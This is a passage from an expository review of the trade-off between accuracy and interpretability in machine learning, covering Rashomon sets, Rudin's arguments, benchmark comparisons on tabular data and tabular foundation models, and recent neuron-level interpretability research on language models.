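Real ratios are far smaller. For decision trees with seven levels, Semenova and colleagues count ratios of around 10⁻³⁷% as large. At that ratio, a random draw would need more than 10³⁹ simple models to have a 99% chance of including a good one. The argument therefore depends on simple models being more likely to be good than models drawn at random. Semenova and colleagues also prove that a large Rashomon set contains several simple models if every model in the set has a simple model close to it and similar models have similar errors. They acknowledge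 that most such conditions are hard to verify in practice.

Experiments by Semenova and colleagues support this indirectly. They ran five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to boosted trees, on 38 tabular datasets. Where the Rashomon ratio was largest, all five had training results within about 5 percentage points of each other and did about as well on new data. Semenova and colleagues therefore suggest running several standard methods first. If they perform alike, a search for a readable model is probably worthwhile. However, their margin θ was also 5 points, so a model that is wrong about 15% of cases would count as nearly as good as one that is wrong about 10%, which a lender might not accept.

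### Why noisy data favour simple models

An outcome is noisy when the available data cannot fully determine it. A careful borrower may lose her job, and a reckless one may inherit a house. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that noise leads to simple models in four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of cases, and chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes. Its error rate rises to 26%, and the variance of its error on a single case rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.
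2. Greater variance makes performance on the training data a poorer guide to performance on new data.
3. Analysts notice this gap when they test their models, and switch to a simpler class. On four real datasets, adding noise led a standard selection procedure to choose shallower decision trees.
4. The simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio, so an even simpler model may do just as well. Semenova and colleagues observed the larger ratios on 19 datasets and proved the result for decision trees under certain assumptions.

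Noise raises both the estimation error and the unavoidable error in the table above, so restricting the model prevents more estimation error. This advantage still shrinks as data accumulate. A lender with 2,000 past borrowers has a much better reason than one with 20 million to expect a simple model to be more accurate, even if their customers are equally unpredictable.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

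Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who worked on both studies, draws a practical conclusion from them. In her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, she objects to the common practice of training a black box and adding post hoc explanations. As Crook and colleagues summarise her complaints, such explanations are unfaithful to the model, leave out important information and are unhelpful in most contexts. For example, a network's heatmap for the correct answer, "wolf", can look almost the same as its heatmap for "flute".

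Rudin also argues that black boxes are usually unnecessary, since people who study the data and design better features could build any pattern a black box uses into a readable model. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz describe her best-known example, a three-rule model that uses only a defendant's age and number of past crimes. She reports that it predicts reoffending as accurately as the COMPAS score.

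Rudin restated her case in an April 2026 keynote, which the professional society INFORMS reported in *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026). She described a competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked participants to predict loan defaults with a black box and then explain it. Her team matched the black boxes' accuracy with scoring systems that fit on a single slide. She also described her work on New York's power grid, where models recommended which manholes to repair. Engineers could not make sense of the black boxes' recommendations, but with interpretable models they could spot mistakes, and accuracy improved.

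Rudin thinks earlier researchers blamed classes of models, such as decision trees, for the weakness of the algorithms used to build them. Standard methods build a decision tree one question at a time without checking whether a different first question would produce a better tree. With modern optimisation, her group can list all the optimal and near-optimal trees and let users choose among them, for instance by ruling out trees that break a fairness requirement.

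According to INFORMS, she concludes that nobody can justify defaulting to a black box for uncertain outcomes when interpretable models perform just as well. Few would dispute this as stated, but people disagree about how often interpretable models do perform just as well.

### Replies to Rudin

Crook and colleagues doubt that readable models can exploit every useful pattern. For decades, researchers designed features by hand for recognising images and processing language, with disappointing results. Neural networks that learned their own features then did far better. People understand language, but they can't write down what they know in terms of the tokens or pixels a model receives. Even if they could describe some of the features, there may be too many to encode by hand.

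This objection does not undermine Rudin's central examples, which use credit records and criminal histories. These data come in tables where each column already means something to people, and Grote and Buchholz note that Rudin limits her claim about equal accuracy to this kind of data.

Crook and colleagues also question the argument from the Rashomon set, saying Rudin gives no independent reason to think that the sets are usually large or that large sets contain simple models. The second objection is too strong, because Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove that large sets contain simple models under certain conditions, though they cannot show that those conditions hold in every field. Crook and colleagues add that a decision tree becomes unreadable when it is large enough to make many fine distinctions.

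A simple model may also exist that no one can find, since finding the best decision tree is computationally hard. Rudin replies, in effect, that her group now does this routinely. Both points can be right, because a problem that is hard in the worst case may be manageable for the datasets people actually use.

Crook and colleagues' most useful suggestion is to treat development time as a third factor. Building an accurate, readable model can take months of expert work. A fair comparison would allow the same effort to study the black box, for example by reverse-engineering its internal parts. They concede that saliency maps are incomplete but argue that even an incomplete explanation can expose a fault. They also defend some post hoc methods as faithful because those methods passed the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, but passing that test is only weak evidence of faithfulness.

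### Interpretability has no unit

A chart of accuracy against interpretability needs a scale for both. Researchers can measure accuracy by counting errors on cases the model has not seen, but they have no agreed measure of interpretability. Dziugaite and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that somebody has already sorted the models into interpretable and uninterpretable ones. Their theory therefore can't represent degrees of interpretability, or disagreement about whether a given model is interpretable.

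Most of the debate rests on the assumption that short trees and linear models are easier to understand than random forests. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption on people in *It's Just Not That Simple*. They trained models to predict which Portuguese students would fail their final year and which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. The student task had 168 participants who worked in education, and the housing task had 168 who worked in real estate.

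Every participant used one interpretable model (a decision tree or a linear regression) and one black box (a random forest, with or without SHAP values). For each model, they saw how important each feature was overall. For the interpretable model, they also saw the tree diagram or formula. They then predicted the model's output for one student or house and named its most important feature.

On both tasks, Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes. Participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing. The tree diagram seems to have misled many people into choosing the feature at the top or at the end of a branch, although the overview told them which features were most important. In the housing study, 71 of the 84 people with the linear model and 75 of the 88 with SHAP values chose the house's quality grade. Of the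 76 people with the tree, 30 chose living area, 24 chose size above ground and 20 chose grade.

The size of the accuracy gap depended on how Bell and colleagues measured it. On both datasets, the best black box was right in about 89% of cases and the best interpretable model in about 88%. The gap would be wider if tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses and wanted the expensive ones. Of the houses that the best black box ranked in its top quarter, 85% were expensive, compared with 78% for the best interpretable model.

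That black box was a set of boosted trees, which no participant saw. The random forest in the experiment scored 78%, the same as the decision tree. The study therefore does not show that people understood the most accurate model as well as a readable one.

The experiment's tasks were also narrow. A person may be able to guess a model's usual output from a list of important features and still be unable to notice an error like the asthma rule in the pneumonia data. Grote and Buchholz urge caution about such experiments in general, because participants have nothing at stake and are using the models for the first time. Someone who works with a tree diagram every day might learn to read it properly.

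### What people give up, and for what

Grote and Buchholz know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. They contrast this with fairness, where researchers have proved that certain statistical definitions are incompatible. A similar proof would be difficult here because interpretability has no precise definition that applies everywhere.

They also point out that people want accuracy and interpretability for different reasons. Accurate predictions are valuable in themselves to anyone who wants true beliefs, while interpretability is a means to other ends, such as detecting bias or justifying a decision. One of those ends can be accuracy. The neural network in the pneumonia project had the best score on past patients, but doctors who relied on it might have sent home asthmatic patients who were at high risk of dying. A model that scored slightly lower but could be corrected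 may have made their decisions more accurate in practice.

Grote and Buchholz argue that there is a real trade-off between accuracy and interpretability only if people cannot have both and the choice between them is hard. Predicting reoffending does not meet the first condition if Rudin's three rules are as accurate as COMPAS. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not meet the second. Biologists can treat its predictions as hypotheses and test them in the laboratory, so for now they have good reason to prefer the most accurate model even if they can't interpret it.

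The conflict may also fade with time, because researchers can use a black box to make a discovery and then build a simpler model around it. In her keynote, Rudin described a black box that predicted breast cancer years in advance from mammograms. Her team found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast, which doctors had not recognised as a predictor. A much simpler model based on those differences performed nearly as well. The example supports her preference for readable models, but it also suggests that black boxes can help researchers find out what a readable model should contain.

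Other researchers build part of the explanation into a neural network. One network for mammograms compares regions of a new image with typical examples it has learned, and shows doctors which regions it used. It is almost as accurate as the best black boxes. But Grote and Buchholz note that "interpretable" means something different here. Doctors can follow the comparison because it resembles their own reasoning, but nobody can read the whole network as they could read a short decision tree.

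## How much accuracy do interpretable models give up on tabular data?

Researchers can't determine from theory how often a readable model matches a black box's accuracy, so they have compared the two on large collections of datasets. Most of these comparisons use tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column a feature, as in the lender's records. Rudin's claim of equal accuracy is also about this kind of data.

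### Additive models against black boxes

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, tested seven kinds of generalised additive model, which add up one curve per feature, against seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. Because better settings could give one side an unfair advantage, they tried many for each model, such as different limits on tree depth, and scored them by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on one part of the data and testing on another. This took 68,500 runs, an average of about 245 per model on each dataset.

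They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability on tabular data. This contradicts DARPA's chart, on which better performance always means less explainability, but black boxes could still usually perform slightly better. In an earlier study, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, some of the same researchers reached the same conclusion using five additive models and six traditional ones.

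In *Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2024) report that their interpretable models had an AUC 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points below the best black boxes on hospital data. This means the interpretable models wrongly ordered two to nine more of every thousand pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without. The gap was this small even for models that used only 2.2% of the patient features.

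*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites Hand's finding, from more than 15 years earlier, that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

### Ninety datasets and a misleading 70%

Candelon, Evgeniou, Martens and Sofie Goethals ran a larger comparison on 90 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. According to their popular account in INSEAD Knowledge, *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, companies could have used a more explainable model on almost 70% of the datasets without losing accuracy.

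The study found nearly the reverse. The best black box beat the best interpretable model on 62 of the 90 datasets (69%). The gap was small on most datasets, but the black box led by a very large margin on a few, and the interpretable model was far ahead on a few others. The popular claim is therefore defensible only if small losses in accuracy are ignored.

The study counted a model as "readable" only if it was a decision tree with up to seven leaves, a list of up to seven rules or a logistic regression with up to seven coefficients, because people can hold only about seven items in mind. It left out additive models, which might have narrowed the gap, and boosted trees, which might have widened it. It also picked the best model of each kind by its score on the test data, which favoured the black boxes because they had more candidates.

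The accuracy gap tended to be larger where no straight line could separate the two outcomes. It tended to be smaller in noisier data, which fits the argument of Semenova, Chen and colleagues that noise favours simple models.

The researchers also trained small models on the best black box's predictions instead of the real outcomes. On average this made the small models slightly more accurate, perhaps because the black box had filtered out some noise. Such a surrogate can replace the black box as well as explain it. But this method does not always improve accuracy. Eshbaugh's linear surrogate predicted insurance costs worse than an ordinary linear regression did.

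### Which interpretable models do best?

A lender that wants an interpretable model still has to choose a method. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, using over 700,000 training runs. It compared these methods only with each other, so its results don't show how much accuracy any of them gives up relative to a black box.

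Nine of the methods predicted numbers, such as prices, on 137 datasets. Seven predicted yes-or-no outcomes on the other 79. (Four types of model, including decision trees, took part in both contests.)

For predicting numbers, the ranking was clear. The best methods were explainable boosting machines, a type of additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula that fits the data. Billa and colleagues had removed artificial datasets, many of which came from exact physical equations and would have given symbolic regression an unfair advantage. They could also predict which method would do well from a dataset's properties, such as how linear its relationships were.

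For yes-or-no outcomes, no method reliably performed best, and the same properties were little help in predicting which one would. Ana's lender makes this kind of prediction, so it would have to try several methods.

Billa and colleagues also describe an "interpretability tax" on computing time. Methods that search for the smallest adequate model, such as optimal decision trees, took much longer to train than standard ones. The extra time hardly matters to a lender that trains one model a year, but it adds to the months of expert work that Crook and colleagues want critics of black boxes to take into account.

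### Evidence of a cost

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found a wider gap than the intensive-care study did. They trained four kinds of black box (random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines) on 13 real datasets. They tuned each model and repeated the whole procedure on 20 random splits of the data. On the datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear model.

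Out of 1,000 pairs of cases, the black boxes put about 83 in the wrong order and the additive model about 100, which is a fifth more mistakes. The figure of 0.917 is an average over four types of black box, so the best one for each dataset was probably further ahead. But the additive model had only single-feature curves, and adding terms for pairs of features, as Caruana and colleagues did, might have narrowed the gap.

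The loss of accuracy is easier to see with text. In *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025), Atrey and colleagues compared models that infer ratings from written reviews. Performance generally improved as interpretability declined, although an interpretable model was sometimes the better choice. A plausible reason for the general pattern is that a word's meaning depends on its context. For example, a model that gives each word a fixed weight cannot capture how "not" changes the meaning of "good".

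Atrey and colleagues measured interpretability with a composite score they devised. Interpretability has no agreed unit, so another score could have ranked the models differently. Obster also reports a negative correlation between interpretability and predictive performance in data on bicycle traffic from four cities.

### Rebuilding a black box from its explanations

A lender might hope to avoid the cost by keeping the black box and explaining it afterwards. Selbæk and Hammer's main experiment shows what such an explanation leaves out. Their idea is that anyone who has a good description of how a model uses its features should be able to reconstruct the model's predictions from it. They read off the effect of each feature for a new case and add up the effects:

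Rebuilt prediction = constant + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + cₚ(xₚ)

Each c is a curve taken from the explanation. Partial dependence and ALE give these curves directly. For SHAP, the researchers sort the training cases into 20 groups by a feature's value, average the feature's SHAP values within each group and join the averages into a curve. For LIME, they first turn each slope into a contribution by multiplying it by the feature's distance from its average. They adjust only the constant, to match the model's average output, and do not train the curves further.

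They then compare the rebuilt predictions with the black box's predictions for unseen cases. R² was 0.80 for SHAP, 0.71 for ALE, 0.70 for partial dependence and 0.54 for LIME. When they shuffled the values along each curve, R² fell below zero for all four methods, which confirms that the score depends on what the explanation contains.

For the lender's formula, the partial dependence curves add up to the same linear surrogate, which has a fidelity of 0.90. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if features are independent, as they are among the lender's applicants, no other sum of single-feature curves approximates the model better. The remaining 10% comes from the interaction between debt and guarantor.

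A lender that explains a black box with one curve per feature therefore gives people no more information than an additive model would. The results on real outcomes are consistent with this, since predictions rebuilt from SHAP had an AUC of 0.895, close to the additive model's 0.900. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black boxes' remaining advantage to interactions. If they are right, the curves leave out the interactions that justify using a black box.

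The proof does not cover correlated features, which most real datasets have. SHAP did better than partial dependence on 12 of the 13 real datasets. With independent artificial features, partial dependence did slightly better, as the theory predicts.

The result is also limited to curves for single features, and other explanations can convey more. Plots for pairs of features show some interactions. Ana's SHAP values add up exactly to the difference between her score and the baseline, including the effects of interactions. The loss occurs only when someone averages many people's values into a curve. A counterfactual comes from querying the black box itself, so anyone can still check it exactly.

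### Tabular foundation models

The black boxes in these comparisons are no longer the most accurate available. Kruschel and colleagues released the first version of their study in September 2024, when boosted trees were the usual model to beat on tabular data. Since then, tabular foundation models have outperformed boosted trees on several benchmarks.

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of artificial datasets. The lender would give it a table of past borrowers, including who repaid, and add a row for Ana. Without any training on the lender's data, the network then predicts, in one pass, whether she will repay. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) reports that the first version of TabPFN, in 2022, could handle up to 1,000 rows. TabPFN-2.5 can handle 50,000, and a rival,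 TabICL, can handle 500,000.

When *TabArena*, a continually updated leaderboard, launched in 2025, boosted trees were still strong contenders, and foundation models excelled mainly on smaller datasets. By mid-2026 the top four single models were all foundation models, according to Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*. Mindful Modeler's *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* cautions that researchers from the lab behind TabPFN are involved in the leaderboard, but sees no sign of impropriety. TabArena has also begun to rank models on test cases that are not a random sample from the same source as the training cases, which is closer to what a lender faces when the economy changes.

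Tests by the industry analysts at AIMultiple showed a similar pattern. On tables with over 10,000 rows and both numbers and categories, the best foundation models had an average AUC of 89.2%, against 87.6% for the best boosted trees. On small, purely numerical tables, logistic regression came close to the leading foundation model, with 91.2% against 93.7%. On small mixed tables its AUC was only 77.5%, though mixed tables seem to be harder for every model.

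An additive model that matched boosted trees in 2024 may therefore be a point or two behind the best black-box model now. Foundation models are also harder to interpret than the models they replaced, because each prediction depends on the entire table of past cases as well as the network.

### Predictions as averages of past cases

Miftachov and colleagues tried to make these models more readable without losing the extra accuracy. Their method, KernelICL, keeps most of TabICL but replaces its last step with a weighted average:

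Prediction = w₁ × y₁ + w₂ × y₂ + … + wₙ × yₙ

Here y is 1 for a past borrower who repaid and 0 for one who didn't. The weights add up to 1 and are larger for borrowers whom the network scores as more similar to the applicant. Suppose four past borrowers have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for Ana, and all except the second repaid. Her predicted chance of repaying is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7, and the lender can look up all four files.

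With thousands of borrowers, small weights on many people would make such a list useless. Miftachov and colleagues therefore calculate how many cases effectively count towards a prediction:

Effective number of cases = exp(−Σ wᵢ × log wᵢ)

Five cases with equal weights give exactly 5. The results below are averages over 55 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes:

| Model | Accuracy | Effective share of training cases |
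|---|---|---|
| TabICL, average of 32 runs | 83.33% | – |
| TabICL, single run | 83.05% | – |
| KernelICL, weights for all cases | 82.88% | 28.8% |
| KernelICL, number of neighbours tuned | 82.79% | 11.9% |
| KernelICL, five neighbours | 81.28% | 0.3% |

The reported accuracy loss of 0.2 points compares a single run of TabICL with the version of KernelICL that weights every case. The loss is 0.45 points when compared with TabICL's default, which averages 32 runs. For a lender with 10,000 past borrowers, an effective share of 28.8% would mean about 2,900 files per applicant. The version with five neighbours is the only one in the table that a clerk could check by hand, and it is 1.8 points less accurate than a single run of TabICL.

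KernelICL is harder to interpret than the ordinary nearest-neighbour method, which Billa and colleagues count as interpretable. Both predict from similar past cases. With the nearest-neighbour method, anyone can calculate how far apart two applicants are, but KernelICL uses a large neural network to determine similarity, so people can read only its last step.

Miftachov and colleagues checked what the network treats as similar in one diabetes dataset. With five neighbours, KernelICL was right about 75.3% of patients and the ordinary nearest-neighbour method about 68.8%. KernelICL's neighbours also resembled the patient more closely in blood glucose and body mass index, the main risk factors in the medical literature. This is encouraging, but it is a post hoc explanation of the part of the network that nobody can read.

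KernelICL is best described as a black box with a faithful local explanation, like the mammogram network that shows doctors similar images. Ana could learn whose repayment records counted in her case, but not why the network rates those people as similar to her. She also couldn't use the list to work out what would happen if she halved her debt, because the network would then recalculate every weight.

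### A separate formula for each applicant

Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, describe an alternative that shows the contribution of each feature instead of a list of cases. For Ana's lender, it would work like this:

1. A foundation model predicts the outcome for every past borrower, without seeing that borrower's own result.
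2. The program fits one linear model to these predictions for the whole dataset.
3. When Ana applies, the program uses the foundation model to find the past borrowers most similar to her.
4. It fits a second linear model to the errors that the first one makes on those borrowers.
5. It adds the two models together and uses the resulting formula to score Ana.

Each feature contributes its weight in a person's formula times the difference between that person's value and the average. These weights are exact because the linear formula itself makes the decision, whereas LIME's weights may misrepresent the black box that makes it.

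Across 386 evaluations, the method was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2, the foundation model it relies on. The method beat CatBoost, a popular boosted-tree model, in 266 of the evaluations. The loss is larger than KernelICL's 0.2 points, but the two studies used different datasets and foundation models, so the figures are not directly comparable.

Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions don't explain how the features affect the choice of similar borrowers or the weights in the formula. If Ana paid off some of her debt, the program might pick other borrowers and give her another formula, so she couldn't use her current weight for debt to work out her new score. The lender also has no single formula to show an auditor, because every applicant gets a different one. The method fully explains the arithmetic behind one score, but it offers much less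 of a global or counterfactual explanation than an additive model does.

### Why the answers differ so much

The choice of datasets can make the gap look trivial or enormous. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, compared two interpretable models with boosted trees on seven datasets. Their measure was macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses members of a class or wrongly assigns other cases to it:

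| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Boosted trees | Gap to the better interpretable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.015 |
| Customers leaving a bank | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.015 |
| Income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.028 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 | 0.036 |
| Car ratings | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.042 |
| Forest type | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.098 |
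| Hand gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.190 |

The gap on the credit data, which has only 1,000 cases, could be due to chance. A study of only the first two datasets would have found almost no loss of accuracy, while a study of only the last two would have supported Breiman's grades. One likely reason for the difference is how much the features depend on each other. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose performance where interactions among many features dominate, but remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

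Elhadri and colleagues' own model, XNNTab, nearly closes the gap on the gesture data, with a score of 0.634. It is a neural network whose internal features they extract with a sparse autoencoder and describe with short rules. They call it fully interpretable, but it gains accuracy partly by being harder to read. A prediction of forest type uses 115 active features on average, and the rules can describe features poorly. One feature in the income data has the rule "female, aged 18 or under, and working at most 24 hours a week", which covers only 24% of the people who strongly activate it.

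Tuning can matter as much as the choice of data. Burning Cost (2026), a blog about insurance pricing, reports on a review of 143 papers that compared types of model. Between 76% and 97% of the variation in relative performance depended on which research team ran the comparison, not the type of model. Most of the neural networks in the review were tiny, so these percentages may not apply to current models. But *TabArena* also found that results depended heavily on the validation method and on whether researchers combined several tuned versions of a model.

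The results for KernelICL, the local linear method and XNNTab warrant caution because each method's inventors ran the comparison. Miftachov and colleagues, for example, tuned KernelICL separately for each dataset but left the boosted trees at their default settings.

The accuracy gap between interpretable models and more complex ones is most likely to be negligible on datasets of a few thousand noisy records where each column is meaningful on its own. On such data, differences of less than a percentage point are hard to distinguish from the effects of tuning. The gap is likely to matter for large datasets with strong interactions, and for text or sensor readings. Even a small gap can matter when a model is used for many decisions. A lender that decides a million applications a year would make 2,000 more mistakes with a model that is 0.2 percentage points less accurate. Whether that is too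 many depends on what each mistake costs and on how many other errors people could find and correct by reading the model.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with a linear model or a decision tree, then trying an additive model, then more complex ones, and measuring the gain at each step. If the lender tunes each model equally well and tests them all on its own records, it can find out how much accuracy a readable model would give up for its own applicants.

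## Do language models get harder to interpret as they get more capable?

Tabular foundation models predict better than boosted trees but are harder to interpret, and language models are larger still. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) writes that the field's standard assumption is that language models become harder to analyse as they grow, but that researchers have rarely tested this under controlled conditions.

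A language model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its capability is how well it performs tasks, which depends on its size, training and architecture (the way its parts are arranged). Larger models in the same family are usually more capable, but a new model can beat an older one of the same size. An increase in size or capability could make a model's neurons, circuits or written reasoning harder to interpret, and the evidence is different for each.

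### Concepts that share neurons

Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. For example, one neuron in an early image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with too few neurons spreads each concept over many of them. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes it, each concept has its own direction, meaning a particular combination of activations, and the directions are nearly perpendicular. A network with only two neurons could store three concepts like this:

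Cat = (1, 0)

Car = (−0.5, 0.87)

Boat = (−0.5, −0.87)

The two numbers are the activations of the first and second neuron. To check for a concept, a later part of the network multiplies the current activations by that concept's numbers, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. For a picture of a cat, the check for "cat" gives 1 and the other two give 0, so the network can distinguish all three concepts. If a cat and a car appear together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for "cat" and "car" each give only 0.5. If all three concepts appear, the activations cancel out and all three checks give 0. This method therefore works only for concepts that rarely occur together. With thousands of neurons, a network can fit in many more directions, and they interfere with each other much less.

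The grouping in this example is arbitrary, since the network would work just as well if "car" and "boat" swapped places. Studying one neuron would therefore reveal little, so many researchers first train sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

A network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. For example, two neurons could represent two concepts as (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Each neuron would then respond to both concepts, even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

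The theory also doesn't clearly predict whether larger models are harder to interpret. A larger model has more neurons, but the number of concepts it has to fit into them may grow even faster.

### The case against superposition

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its best-known evidence for superposition. He had helped find some of that evidence.

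Much of it came from InceptionV1, the network with the cat and car neuron. When researchers first studied its last layer, they found almost none of the neurons easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

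He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and all of them were broadly readable. One neuron in a small version might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for particular kinds. If superposition were the explanation, a shortage of neurons should have made single neurons respond to unrelated concepts.

Cammarata also reinterprets two famous examples. The cat and car neuron was responding to a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review. In the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, the network seemed to store a car among dog neurons for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now finds that no later neuron retrieves it, and he knows of no other published example.

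For language models, his evidence is more tentative. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its least strict measure. The tools and criteria changed along with the models, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not show that models became easier to interpret.

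Whether a neuron looks polysemantic also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. He calls this recursive generalisation, and thinks it accounts for most of the remaining neurons that look polysemantic. The connection makes sense once someone has traced the history, but a person who knew only that the neuron detected "iy" would not have expected it to respond to "do it yourself". If "related" is defined broadly enough, hardly any neuron would seem to mix unrelated things. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on such choices, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

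### Testing what neurons do

A stricter test is whether someone can predict a neuron's behaviour from a description of it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported such tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only some of its groups of neurons, called experts.

They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts the model was using. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which parts of the network drive each neuron and which parts use its output, and grouped the results into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron that is mainly about Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

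AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues also switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with ones simulated token by token from the descriptions. This repaired 73% as much of the damage as the best possible replacement would. The descriptions could also be used to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

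The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because a passage about Colorado is easy to distinguish from random text. The 73% is stronger evidence, although it covers only strong activations. The small rise in loss is an average, so the model could have lost some rare behaviour entirely with little effect on the figure, just as a surrogate can match 99.9% of the lender's decisions and still miss the village rule.

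Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had tested neurons in another way in January 2026. They wanted to know how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. Their data consisted of pairs such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". They used 300 pairs to rank the neurons by influence and 40 new pairs to test the result. In the test, they kept only the highest-ranked neurons and set all the others to their average activation:

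Faithfulness of a circuit = (score with the circuit − score with no neurons) / (score of the whole model − score with no neurons)

The score is the model's preference for the correct verb form over the incorrect one. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit scores as well as the whole model. Arora and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, removing the circuit to see whether the preference disappeared. About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect results on both tests, and a circuit of roughly 100 could control the model's behaviour.

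Earlier researchers had found that circuits of neurons were much larger than circuits of learned features. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to two choices of method. The earlier researchers had measured the combined output of a layer of neurons instead of the activations of individual neurons, which made the circuits about 100 times larger. They had also ranked neurons with integrated gradients, which can be noisy in deep networks. With a better ranking method, circuits of neurons were as small as circuits of learned features. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model, whereas learned features only approximate it.

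The same method reproduced the Dallas example. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that connect a city to its state, and changing these neurons' activations changed the capital the model named.

A third study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. Each neuron in a language model adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by the neuron's current activation, to the model's running computation. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for questions on two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John". An automatically written description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John".

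Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. The "John" neuron shows that this does not mean 99% of neurons respond to only one kind of text. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

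Older evidence suggests the opposite. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, explanations based on single neurons were less complete and harder for people to understand than those based on combinations of neurons. Cammarata's results with InceptionV1 suggest that AlexNet's older architecture could be responsible, but nobody seems to have retrained AlexNet to test this.

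### Readable neurons and unexplained behaviour

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* summarises several sceptical reactions to Cammarata's essay that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall outlook much. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

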